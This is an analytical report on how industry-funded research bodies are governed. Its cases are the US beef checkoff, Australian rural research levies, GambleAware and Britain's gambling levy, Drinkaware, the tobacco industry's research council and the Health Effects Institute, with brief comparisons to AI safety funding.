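In 2017 Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, introduced the Opportunities for Fairness in Farming Act. It would bar checkoff boards from hiring organisations that lobby on farm policy, prohibit conflicts of interest and attacks on other products, and require boards to publish their budgets and payments. The Senate voted 57 to 38 against adding a version of it to the 2018 farm bill. Sponsors have reintroduced the bill several times, but it has not become law. In 2023 the House voted 377 to 49 against a separate proposal to cut off funds for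 the Agriculture Department's work on checkoffs.

The ban on hiring lobbyists would affect the beef dollar more than anything else in the bill. NCBA would have to give up lobbying, give up its contracts, or split in two. Supporters of the present arrangement reply that NCBA has the staff and experience to run national campaigns, and that a new contractor would cost more and know less. A split could also be in name only, with the same people still working closely together. Under the bill, producers would still control the boards. A similar question would arise over the AI Safety Fund if the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that manages it, started lobbying for its members.

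### Should those who pay decide?

Farm groups usually defend producer control by saying that producers supply the money. Producer control also has some practical advantages. Farmers know which problems cost them most, are more likely to use results they asked for, and have a strong reason to notice waste. They may also refuse to keep paying if others spend the money. The funding argument is stronger for the American checkoffs than for the Australian corporations, since taxpayers supply nearly half of the Australian research money.

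The defence is strongest when the people who pay also receive the benefits and bear the harms. The hypothetical projects below show how it weakens as those groups overlap less. Each project costs $1, of which farmers pay 50 cents under matching. In these examples, farmers support a project only if they gain more than they pay.

| Research project | Farmers' gain | Everyone else's gain | Would farmers pay $1? | Would they pay 50 cents? |
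|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-yielding wheat | $3.00 | $0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping soil in place | $0.70 | $1.00 | No | Yes |
| Cleaner rivers downstream | $0.20 | $3.00 | No | No |
| Harm from a common pesticide | −$0.50 | $4.00 | No | No |

Public money is wasted on the wheat research, which farmers would have paid for anyway, but well spent on the soil research. The disagreement in Australia arose mainly because the Productivity Commission thought much of the corporations' work resembled the wheat research, while the department thought much of it resembled the soil research. Farmers would agree to the river research only if the government paid more than 80 cents of each dollar. No subsidy would be enough for the pesticide research, because farmers expect its findings to hurt them even if the study is free.

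Farmers' bodies fund some research with wide benefits. AFDJ's *Grower levies of $573.2 million form part of $1.3 billion spent* reports that the Australian corporations have invested in 320 projects to reduce emissions since 2022, worth a total of $384 million. GRDC has $150 million in joint investments of this kind, including a $38 million project to help growers measure and manage greenhouse gases on their farms. These sums are too large to dismiss as publicity, but the projects may still serve the funders' own interests more than the wider public's. Buyers may soon want low-emission grain, and the government that matches the levies has an emissions target.

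Many Australian wool growers cut skin from around a lamb's tail, a practice called mulesing, to prevent flies from laying eggs there. In 2004, under pressure from campaigners and overseas retailers, the industry promised to end the practice by 2010. The industry's levy-funded company abandoned that deadline in 2009. It has spent heavily from growers' levies on pain relief and on breeding sheep that don't need the operation. It also used levies to sue the animal-rights group PETA over a boycott campaign that publicised the harm, and settled the case in 2007. Growers had reasons other than cost to oppose a quick ban, because an unmulesed sheep can die painfully from flystrike.

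Producers can also affect research by choosing which questions to fund. The beef checkoff helped pay for a 2012 trial in which 36 people with raised cholesterol ate several controlled diets. Roussell and colleagues found that a diet low in saturated fat that included lean beef every day lowered "bad" cholesterol about as much as a standard heart-healthy diet with much less beef. Nothing suggests the result was wrong, and it is useful to people who like beef. A study of whether Americans would be healthier eating less beef would have cost about as much, but a board of cattle producers had no reason to commission it.

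A few public members would not necessarily change that choice, because producers would still hold most of the votes. Rural Research Australia would have given such questions a separate budget, but it would also have added another bureaucracy and weakened links with farmers. It would not have dealt with harms that farmers already understand and have no reason to stop causing. The Productivity Commission warned in its *Submission to the Rural Research and Development Council* (2011) that research policy should not distract governments from measures that make producers take account of the environmental damage they cause. A levy-funded study of polluted rivers can take five years, during which it can serve as a reason not to regulate the farms upstream.

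## Gambling-harm research in Britain before and after the compulsory levy

British gambling companies pay for research into harm to their own customers that could lead to limits on their products, whereas farmers pay levies for research they expect to profit from. From 2012 the gambling companies made voluntary contributions to a charity that gambling executives helped to run. By October 2018 the charity, by then called GambleAware, had no industry trustees but still relied on those contributions. Since April 2025 the companies have paid a compulsory levy, which public bodies spend.

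### A charity with gambling executives on its board

Until 2012, one charity, the Great Foundation, raised money from the gambling industry, and another, the Responsible Gambling Fund, gave it out. The Fund received £5.1 million in the year to March 2011 and spent £6.1 million, according to the Charity Commission's *THE RESPONSIBLE GAMBLING FUND*. In December 2011 the two charities announced that they would merge, and Companies House records show that two gambling executives, Neil Goulden and Nick Harding, joined the Fund's board that month. The merger created the Responsible Gambling Trust, which later became GambleAware. This reduced administration somewhat, but the people who asked companies for money now also decided on grants. The Frontier Model Forum's takeover of the AI Safety Fund had a similar effect.

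Civil Society's *Responsible Gambling Trust restructures board* (2012) lists the charity's trustees in May 2012. Five came from the industry, including the chief executives of the bookmakers Ladbrokes and Gala Coral, and three were independent. Goulden, the chair, was also from the industry. The charity's definition of independence was strict for its time. According to InterGame, it excluded people with ties to gambling companies, treatment providers or the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission. It did not exclude politicians, and one of the three independents was a former gambling minister.

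SBC News (2015) reported that by 2015 the board had 11 trustees, balanced between industry and independent members, with a non-voting chair. If five of the ten voting trustees came from industry and five were independent, industry could no longer pass a proposal alone, but it could still block one.

Every licensed company had to donate something, but the Gambling Commission had no power to set the amount, so a company could pay almost nothing without breaking the rules. The charity recommended 0.1% of gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the money they win back. The Responsible Gambling Trust (2015) calculated that this should have raised £7.8 million, and that about a dozen large and mid-sized donors were together underpaying by about £1 million. By January 2016 it was raising more than £6.5 million a year. Most of its spending went on treatment, largely through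 the charity GamCare.

The trustees had limited control over research. The Responsible Gambling Strategy Board, a separate group of official advisers, set national research priorities with the Gambling Commission, and the charity commissioned the studies. An industry trustee could not remove a question from the national list, but could influence how the charity framed the study, how much it spent and whom it hired.

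### Independent trustees and voluntary money

Industry trustees left in stages. In June 2016 Kate Lampard, a former barrister and health service executive, replaced Goulden as chair, and independents became a majority for the first time. The panel that selected her had no industry member, only a Gambling Commission nominee, a recruitment adviser and the charity's senior independent trustee (City A.M., *Responsible Gambling Trust appoints non-betting industry chair of trustee board*). In 2017 the charity limited trustees to two three-year terms, and its two longest-serving trustees, both from the industry, stepped down. It also set up a separate committee for dealing with companies (GambleAware, 2017). The last two industry trustees retired in October 2018.

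Gambling companies gave GambleAware more money after they lost their seats on its board, probably because the government could force them to pay. Contributions rose from about £47 million in 2022/23 to £86.5 million in 2023/24. A 2005 law had given ministers the power to impose a levy, and political pressure to use it was growing. In 2019 the largest companies promised to raise their contributions in steps to 1% of their yield, ten times the old recommendation. The charity's spending changed much less than its income. In 2023/24 it spent £52.5 million, according to the Charity Commission's *GAMBLEAWARE*. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) puts its spending in about 2022/23 at roughly £25 million on treatment, £20 million on prevention and £9 million on research. GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements*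 (2025) reports £37.7 million on treatment, £7.4 million on prevention and £3.8 million on research two years later. The two documents may classify publicity campaigns differently, which would distort the figures for treatment and prevention. Research is easier to compare, and its share fell from about 17% to 8%. No industry trustee sat on the board in either year. By the second year the charity was preparing to hand over its work, and it probably put keeping treatment services open ahead of starting long studies.

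Independent trustees paid for some research that companies had reason to dislike. In May 2024 GambleAware recommended replacing the industry's advertising slogan, "Take Time To Think", with health warnings. It based this advice on research with more than 7,000 participants. According to the University of Bristol, GambleAware also gave £4 million to a research centre at the university, and an independent panel moderated the selection.

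The clearest sign of the change in the board is the charity's position on its own funding. In its 2015 annual report, when industry held about half the seats, the charity praised the voluntary system for bringing companies into research and harm prevention. From 2017, with an independent majority, it called for a compulsory levy. Gambling executives would probably not have voted for a levy that forced their own companies to pay. But politicians and health researchers were also turning against the voluntary system, so a mixed board might eventually have changed its position.

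### What researchers did not study

Rebecca Cassidy and two other anthropologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, made the best-known case against industry funding in *Fair Game* (2014). They interviewed more than 100 people in several countries, including researchers, officials and industry staff, and concluded that the field depended on the industry for money and data and had few rules on disclosing ties. They also found that funders preferred to ask what was wrong with problem gamblers rather than what was dangerous about the products.

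Interviews are a good way to learn why researchers avoid a subject, because a study that nobody proposes leaves no record. But people who feel that funders have shut them out have more reason than others to agree to an interview, and anonymous accounts are hard to check. *Fair Game* also covers several countries, so not all of its criticism applies to the British charity.

The sharpest dispute in Britain was about fixed-odds betting terminals, the roulette-style machines in betting shops that let customers stake up to £100 every 20 seconds. The charity commissioned research on them while Goulden was chair. A few months later, Goulden and Richard Glynn, the chief executive of Ladbrokes and a trustee in 2012, wrote a lobbying strategy for bookmakers. They advised bookmakers to learn from the car industry, which nobody blames for road accidents. After the Guardian reported this, a critic suggested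 on PoliticsHome that this way of thinking might explain why the research had avoided questions about the machines themselves, such as the size of the stake. Goulden announced in January 2016 that he was leaving, saying that five years was long enough.

The leaked document shows that the chair had a serious conflict of interest, but not that he chose the research questions. He wrote it after the charity had commissioned the studies and official advisers had helped to set the priorities. Still, the missing question mattered for policy, and in 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2.

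May van Schalkwyk, Benjamin Hawkins and Mark Petticrew (2022) analysed the language of industry-funded gambling lessons for young people in the UK. They found that the lessons presented gambling as a normal part of life and harm as a result of poor choices that pupils could avoid if they knew more. The lessons contained much less about how companies design and sell their products. The findings depend on how the researchers interpreted the texts. They did not have a matching set of lessons without industry funding, and they could not observe whether donors had influenced the wording.

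If that reading is right, removing industry trustees from GambleAware did not change the way such lessons explained harm. One possible reason is that some of the money went from the industry to the charities that wrote the lessons without passing through GambleAware. Charities that hoped for more money may also have avoided blaming companies. Or the writers may have believed that teaching individuals was the best way to help them.

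GambleAware mainly answered its critics by saying that none of its trustees, managers or decision makers had any connection to the industry. It also pointed to the official advisers who set research priorities. These are good answers to the charge that companies chose its projects, but weaker ones to the charge that it depended on a few donors, since four companies supplied the vast majority of contributions. Some researchers refused to apply for its grants because of where the money came from, which would have left a less critical group of applicants, however fairly the trustees judged them.

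### How the levy works

The levy began on 6 April 2025. The Gambling Commission collects it from every licensed company that owes more than £10, and each rate applies to the previous year's yield. (Charity lotteries pay on a different basis, and the National Lottery is exempt.)

| Type of gambling | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
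| Bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and machine suppliers | 0.1% |

Online companies pay the highest rate because the government links some online products to higher rates of problem gambling, and because casinos and shops cost more to run. An online company with a yield of £1 billion owes £11 million. It would have given £1 million under the charity's old recommendation and £10 million under the 2019 promise. The levy therefore changed little for the biggest donors, but it cost far more for online companies that had been giving almost nothing.

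Murray (2025) told Parliament that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90–100 million a year the government had expected. Later years may bring in less, because the Gambling Commission has since decided that the levy applies only to revenue from customers in Great Britain.

Half the levy money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. NHS England leads on treatment in England, and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department, leads on prevention there. The Scottish and Welsh governments get their own shares for both. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, runs the research programme, and a small part of the research money goes to the Gambling Commission for its own studies.

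These shares give research some protection, because NHS England can't take money from it when treatment costs rise. But ministers set the shares as policy, not in the regulations that created the levy, and could change them without a new law. The first formal review is due by 2030.

A Gambling Levy Programme Board oversees the whole system. All its members represent government departments or the Scottish and Welsh governments. The culture secretary and the Treasury give final approval to the allocations. Gambling companies asked for a role in governance, but the government gave them no seats. The companies had argued that they had useful knowledge and that an advisory group without them would be biased against gambling.

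The levy has removed industry members from decisions about spending without adding public members in their place. The government had planned an advisory group that could include doctors, academics, charities and people harmed by gambling. By December 2025 ministers had renamed it a "delivery group" and described it as a meeting of officials and the bodies that spend the money. They promised to involve people with experience of gambling harm some other way, but had not decided how. The levy also leaves the money with ministers, who have other reasons to want a healthy gambling industry, including the large amount of tax it pays.

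### What the levy has paid for

Innovate UK's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts research funding for 2025–26 at £22.1 million. That is more than twice what GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. By August 2026 UKRI had funded a national evidence centre, 32 rapid reviews of existing studies, 19 research partnerships and several fellowships. An £18 million competition for further projects, offering up to £2 million each, closes on 8 December 2026, according to UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*.

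UKRI invited studies of "operator practices", including which products carry the most risk and why, which is close to the question critics accused the old charity of avoiding. Judging by their titles, though, only four of the 32 reviews so far are mainly about the industry's conduct or rules that would restrict it. These four cover limits on marketing, sponsorship in sport, policies that affect the whole population, and the commercial causes of harm. Several others touch on the industry, for example through cryptocurrency or social media. Most of the reviews are about particular groups of people, treatment, or problems that accompany gambling, such as debt, crime and poor sleep.

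Industry influence can't easily explain that choice, since gambling companies had no part in it. Researchers propose what they know how to study, and many built their careers under the old system. The government observed that a few researchers had produced most British studies. Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow, who leads the new evidence centre, had worked on the old charity's research on betting machines. Titles are also only a rough guide to content, and the reviews are only the first stage of the programme.

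UKRI bars companies that pay the levy from receiving any of the research money and restricts their co-funding of projects. It expects researchers not to take money from those companies while they hold a grant. Researchers who need a company's data may deal with it if UKRI approves in advance and the company neither funds nor co-writes the work. But the levy does not oblige companies to hand over data, so a company that has lost its influence over grants can still prevent a study of its own customers by withholding records, unless the regulator can make it share them.

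The prevention money caused more argument. In April 2026 OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) listed provisional grants worth £25.4 million over two years for 33 charities and community groups. GamCare and YGAM were to get 28% of it. The gambling industry's trade association had given them £10 million in 2020 for a national education programme. Some groups with no history of industry funding got nothing, and LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) reported fears that the old system would continue under another name.

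OHID made applicants promise to take no direct funding from the industry, except from lotteries, after 1 April 2026. It also made them review any materials they had developed with money from the industry or GambleAware, which partly answers van Schalkwyk and colleagues. It did not exclude charities for past funding, which would have ruled out many of those with experience of running services. In November OHID added seven groups, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved parents after gambling-related suicides. It is a prominent critic of industry funding. English councils are also getting £12 million a year for prevention.

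GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026, and NHS England took over treatment the next day. The charity's trustees had decided in July 2025 that it no longer had a role. In the month before the handover, the government had to set up a short-term fund for charities, and GambleAware's chief executive complained to MPs of late funding decisions and a fragmented system, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware, regarding the closure* (2026). The founder of Deal Me Out, another gambling-harm organisation, told SBC News (2026) that the closures could drive experienced staff out of the field.

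### Board seats, compulsion and grant-making

The three main changes came at different times.

| Period | Industry trustees on the charity's board | Payment | Who awarded grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to mid-2016 | Half or more | Voluntary | The charity |
| Mid-2016 to October 2018 | A minority | Voluntary | The charity |
| October 2018 to March 2025 | None | Voluntary | The charity |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | None | Compulsory | UKRI for new research, the charity for most other work |
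| Since April 2026 | The charity has closed | Compulsory | Public bodies |

The change in board seats is the easiest to isolate, because it was complete more than six years before the levy began. After it, the charity campaigned for the levy and for stronger warnings on advertisements. There is much less sign that the change affected how the charity divided its money. Its income rose about sevenfold between early 2016 and 2022/23, so it would have spent more on everything anyway, and the share spent on research then halved while the board remained wholly independent.

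The effects of compulsion and public grant-making are much harder to separate because the two changes arrived within a year of each other. Compulsion should mainly affect how large and steady the funding is. GambleAware's income nearly doubled in one year, and donors could have cut it just as quickly, so promising a five-year grant would have been risky. UKRI can plan a programme that runs to 2030. In principle, GambleAware could have done the same if the government had given it the levy to spend.

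Whether the increase in research money came mainly from a larger total or a larger share depends almost entirely on which year of the old system was typical. Research's 20% share is £22.1 million, which implies a total of about £110 million. If research had kept its 17% share from 2022/23, it would have received about £18 million of that, so the larger total accounts for about 70% of the rise from £9 million. In 2024/25, research had only 8%, which would have brought it less than £9 million of the new total, so the larger share accounts for about three-quarters of the rise since then. Neither calculation includes research that other bodies paid for.

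The government took grant-making away from GambleAware mainly to increase trust. In its response to the consultation, it mentioned "a perception" that industry inappropriately influenced where the money went, but did not claim to have proved it. Such a perception matters if it stops good researchers from applying or the public from believing the results. But the benefit of greater trust has to be weighed against the disruption of breaking up a system that provided most of the country's gambling treatment. Letting GambleAware's independent trustees spend the levy would have ended the charity's dependence on donors with less disruption, though perhaps without satisfying its critics.

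### Drinkaware's negotiated board

The alcohol industry's equivalent has never moved to a compulsory levy. Drinkaware, a charity that gives the British public information about drinking, grew out of a 2006 agreement between the government and the industry. Drinks companies, supermarkets and pub groups fund it voluntarily. The agreement gave equal numbers of board seats to the industry and to people from health organisations, and a smaller number to public members.

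On such a board, the public members decide the vote when the other two groups disagree, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. But Drinkaware's purpose, which is to inform drinkers, may have mattered more than any vote. Its health trustees could improve a leaflet on safe drinking, but they could not easily turn the charity into a campaign for higher alcohol prices, which public health researchers generally consider more effective.

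In *Be aware of Drinkaware* (2014), Jim McCambridge and colleagues argued that the charity helped the industry by presenting alcohol harm as a matter of individual choice, and that the health experts on its board gave it credibility. They critically analysed the charity's role but did not test how its trustees voted. Petticrew and colleagues (2018) later compared what industry-funded organisations, including Drinkaware, told the public about alcohol and cancer with the scientific evidence. They found that many of these organisations left out or played down the risk, particularly for breast cancer. Drinkaware rejected the criticism.

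An independent review that Drinkaware commissioned, published in 2013, found that many people in public health distrusted the charity, but did not find that companies had improperly influenced the charity's work. The review called for better use of evidence and changes to the board. Drinkaware then moved away from fixed quotas and began to recruit trustees for their skills. It still depends on voluntary contributions from companies that sell alcohol.

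## Tobacco and car-exhaust research paid for by industry

Critics of Drinkaware complained that its health trustees lent credibility to an industry-funded charity. American cigarette companies had relied on independent scientists in a similar way since 1954, when they founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research. Respected academics judged proposals there, yet the council spent four decades largely avoiding the question of whether smoking causes disease. Respected academics also judged proposals at the Health Effects Institute, which was founded in 1980 and also studies harm from its funders' products. But vehicle makers share the institute's cost with the government agency that regulates them, and it has repeatedly published evidence that traffic pollution harms health.

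### The tobacco council's advisory board

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer and produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives to support science rather than shun it, and to use research to sow doubt. In January 1954 the companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to appoint an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the industry.

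The companies did appoint such a board. Its first chair, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, had led the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. Researchers applied to the council for grants, staff screened the applications, and the Scientific Advisory Board judged them. Grantees could generally publish what they found. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the council as saying it gave them "complete scientific freedom in conducting their research".

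Scientists had this freedom only once they had a grant. The cigarette companies were the council's members, elected its directors and paid its costs through voluntary contributions, so they controlled the staff who ran the programme and the size of its budget. The advisory board could choose among the proposals it received but had no say over money the companies spent by other routes.

In a survey of the council's grantees published in 1991, Michael Cummings and colleagues found that the great majority of those who replied believed smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The council could safely fund people with these views because most of them were studying something else. SourceWatch, a wiki hostile to the industry, argues that the council had no need to interfere with research if it picked friendly scientists, but that doesn't describe most of the grantees.

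### Special projects

From the mid-1960s, company lawyers also chose studies, which the council called special projects. The U.S. Department of Justice, which had sued the industry for racketeering, said in its proposed findings to the court (2003) that lawyers recommended projects, the companies approved them, and the Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' senior lawyers, received reports on the work. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) that scores of scientists and research organisations received such grants in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the lawyers bypassed the advisory board.

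According to notes from a 1981 meeting of industry lawyers, a proposal became a council special project if the council's scientific director liked it. If he didn't, the lawyers could fund it through their own account, which also helped keep the research from opponents in lawsuits.

Tobacco companies' lawyers funded research to get expert witnesses and evidence that something other than cigarettes might cause smokers' diseases. They funded the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who argued that personality contributed to cancer. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of internal documents from Brown & Williamson and other tobacco companies, concluded that the lawyers picked projects with little regard for scientific merit.

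The council could also keep control of a study by funding it through a contract instead of a grant. In the early 1970s it moved Freddy Homburger, a Massachusetts researcher who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke, to a contract that let it see his papers before publication. Some of the hamsters developed growths in the larynx. Homburger later testified that a council official and a lawyer had pressed him not to call the growths cancer and had threatened to end his funding. He softened the wording somewhat, but the council still stopped funding him.

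### Where the tobacco money went

The council awarded more than $250 million over its lifetime. The advisory board spent much of the money it controlled on sound basic science, such as how cancers begin and how lungs defend themselves. Comparatively little went to testing whether cigarettes caused disease, although the founders said they had created the council because smokers were worried about that question.

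A panel can produce this result even if every member votes honestly. If 90% of the good proposals are about cell biology, a panel that judges only on merit will give cell biology about 90% of the money. Researchers then see what the council funds and send it more proposals of the same kind. Critics described a similar pattern in British gambling research.

Some people in the industry said privately that science was not the purpose. In 1974 Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at the cigarette company Lorillard, wrote in a memo that the industry had chosen its joint research for reasons such as public relations, politics and litigation. In a 1972 memo quoted in SourceWatch's *The RICO Case against Tobacco*, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", which included encouraging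 research. While the research went on, the companies could tell smokers that scientists had not settled whether smoking was harmful.

After a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for half a century and had used the council to do it. Mooney's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler's finding that lawyers had directed scientists' research. An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

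The companies argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the council had kept its promises. The council's ordinary grants did lead to thousands of published papers, many of them good. But the 1954 advertisement had promised smokers research on tobacco and health, and papers on other subjects did not fulfil that promise. The government's lawyers chose the most damaging memos from millions of pages, but the companies had the chance to put those memos in context at the trial, and Kessler still ruled against them.

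The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies founded in 1988, put some proposals through scientific review and let company executives approve others. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1996) found that most of the reviewed projects did not concern tobacco smoke. Most of the projects that executives approved were about smoke, and these tended to support the industry's position. The reviewers could keep poor science out of their own programme, but they had little effect on what the industry spent on tobacco smoke research, the subject it cared about most.

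These critics also had sponsors. Bero acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. But anyone can now check Bero's reading against the documents, whereas nobody outside the industry could check the council's claims while it was operating.

A 1998 settlement between the industry and American states dissolved both bodies. Kessler later barred the companies from recreating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

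### An institute that carmakers and their regulator both fund

In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and a presentation by the Health Effects Institute describes the research of the time as "dueling, defensive science". The companies would have to pay for tests in any case, and the agency was unlikely to trust the results, so the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to fund a separate nonprofit.

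No one who works for a sponsor may sit on the institute's board. The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the directors, but the board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, who served until 2001. The current chair, Richard Meserve, once led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

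This rule probably favours cautious candidates, as does the double approval in Thomas's plan for an AI regulator. In that plan, however, industry governors sit on the board with the people they help to choose. At the institute, neither sponsor has a vote after the appointment, and the carmakers must agree on candidates with a regulator that usually wants something different.

Most of the directors named in the Health Effects Institute's annual report (2025) are professors or retired heads of universities and scientific bodies. One of them, Catherine Ross, also chairs the board of a large motorists' club. The club is not a sponsor, so the rule on affiliation does not apply, although drivers also have an interest in how strictly the government regulates cars.

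### How the institute keeps choosing and judging apart

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes the process, in which sponsors have a say only at the start:

1. Sponsors, scientists, campaign groups and others suggest questions for a five-year plan.
2. A research committee writes a call for proposals. Sponsors may comment on the draft.
3. Outside experts score the applications, and the research committee recommends which to fund.
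4. The board approves the selected studies after checking that the process was fair.
5. The research committee supervises the work. Outside auditors also check studies that involve human subjects or are likely to matter to regulators.
6. A separate review committee examines the final report with help from outside experts, and writes a critique that the institute publishes with it.

People who chose a study and spent three years supervising it want it to have been worth the money, whoever paid for it. The review committee is separate from the research committee, so it has no such stake. This separation also makes it less useful for a sponsor to win over the research committee, since a weak study would still appear with a published list of its weaknesses.

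Separate review adds little to the cost of research. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent about $403,000 on reviewing studies and $4.8 million on the studies themselves, or roughly 8 cents on review for each dollar of research. Its global and community health programmes do not have review committees yet because they have only recently begun to fund independent studies.

The Health Effects Institute sometimes appoints a panel to assess research it did not fund. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2017) requires panel members to disclose their interests, as committee members must, and allows the institute to send the panel's draft to scientists whose work the panel assessed. Those scientists can correct mistakes before publication, but they also have reason to defend their own results.

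The institute publishes all results, favourable or not, and requires researchers to share their data as far as possible. A 2010 review found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, and a larger one in 2022 linked long-term exposure to several other illnesses. In 2025 the institute published a study by Perry Hystad and colleagues, who found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, but that local measures against congestion seemed to have done little. The first finding supports regulation that carmakers have often resisted, and the second is awkward for some city governments.

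### The Six Cities and American Cancer Society reanalysis

The institute's best-known project grew out of a dispute over two studies of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In the Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, Arden Pope and colleagues used American Cancer Society records on about 550,000 adults and found that the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the least polluted.

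The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the results and demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because its researchers had promised participants confidentiality, but it asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

The institute chose a team through a competition, led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The team first compared samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. It found few errors. After correcting them, it found that the difference in death rates was 28% in the Six Cities data and 18% in the American Cancer Society data, both slightly higher than the original researchers had reported.

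Krewski's team next used other statistical models and tested whether differences in jobs, income, climate or health care could explain the deaths instead. The link remained, but it was stronger among people with less education, and in the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, seemed to account for part of it. A panel drawn from the institute's review committee then assessed the work, and the institute published everything in 2000.

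Both sides had reasons to accept the result. They had agreed in advance on the directors of the body that ran the check, and the analysts had taken no part in the original studies. The analysts also used private data to test explanations proposed by industry's experts, who could not see the data themselves. The EPA kept the evidence for its limits, and the companies got an answer to the charge that nobody could reproduce it.

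Even after agreement on the calculations, industry groups went on disputing whether the particles themselves caused the deaths and whether the limits were worth their cost. In the 2010s some Republicans in Congress again attacked the studies as "secret science" because the data were still private. A reanalysis that uses the same pollution monitors also keeps any errors caused by where officials placed them.

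The institute has also published corrections that weakened the case for regulation. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whose work it had funded, discovered that a default setting in their statistical software had inflated their estimate of the effect of daily pollution on deaths. They had estimated that deaths rose by 0.41% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. In 2003 the institute published new analyses that lowered the figure to between 0.21% and 0.27%.

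### The institute's money in 2025 and 2026

The institute aims for balanced funding from government and industry, but its accounts show that the balance in its main programme has slipped.

| Income ($ millions) | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
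| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If all the industry money went to the main programme, the EPA's share of that programme's funding fell from 45% to 30% in a year. Including the energy contracts, the government still supplied more than half of the institute's total income of $13.3 million. The institute spent $15.7 million and lost $2.5 million, after losing $2.2 million the year before. It had $5.9 million in net assets left, including $3.8 million whose use donors had restricted.

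Part of the drop in EPA grants may reflect timing, because the agency renews its support every five years and the old grant was probably running out. The new grant, worth $15 million, runs from September 2025 to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards. That averages $3 million a year, about 30% less than the agency gave in the year to June 2024. If industry keeps paying $5.3 million a year, the EPA's share will be about 36%.

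Politics could reduce it further. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists the EPA's Office of Research and Development among its funders, but in March 2026 the National Environmental Health Association (2026) described what the country would lose through that office's elimination. The new grant comes from a different part of the agency. The White House has asked Congress to cut the EPA's whole budget by 52% for 2027. The government has already committed the $15 million, so the cut would mainly threaten funding beyond that. The Health Effects Institute says it is looking for more sponsors.

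Joint funding also protects the institute less if the regulator shares the industry's aims. The federal record of the new grant lists "Protecting and Bringing Back American Auto Jobs" among its goals, along with clean air. If an EPA administrator and the carmakers wanted the same kind of director, requiring both to agree would no longer restrain either of them.

### Criticisms and replies

Congress had doubts about the institute early on. At Congress's request, GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined whether the institute had adequate controls, did credible and relevant work, and reduced disputes between the EPA and the carmakers.

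One objection is that sponsors still influence which questions the institute studies. They help with the five-year plan, comment on draft calls for proposals and decide every five years whether to renew their support. The institute replies that its committees set the final priorities and that sponsors have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. This protects individual studies better than the plan, because a committee that knows a renewal is due might leave out a subject both sponsors would dislike, and the published plan would not show the omission.

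This worry is strongest for the institute's energy programme, because oil and gas companies help pay for its research on people who live near their wells. The programme's early results do not look like publicity for the industry. A study led by Meredith Franklin found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study's sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another, led by Jeffrey Collett, suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. Companies could use that finding to argue against a greater distance.

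The institute works slowly, partly because it is careful. It invited proposals on air pollution and COVID-19 in May 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Its report on how the lockdowns affected deaths from air pollution appeared in March 2025. Reliable results may be worth that wait for long-standing questions about car exhaust, but a body that studied products replaced every few months would need a faster process for at least some of its work.

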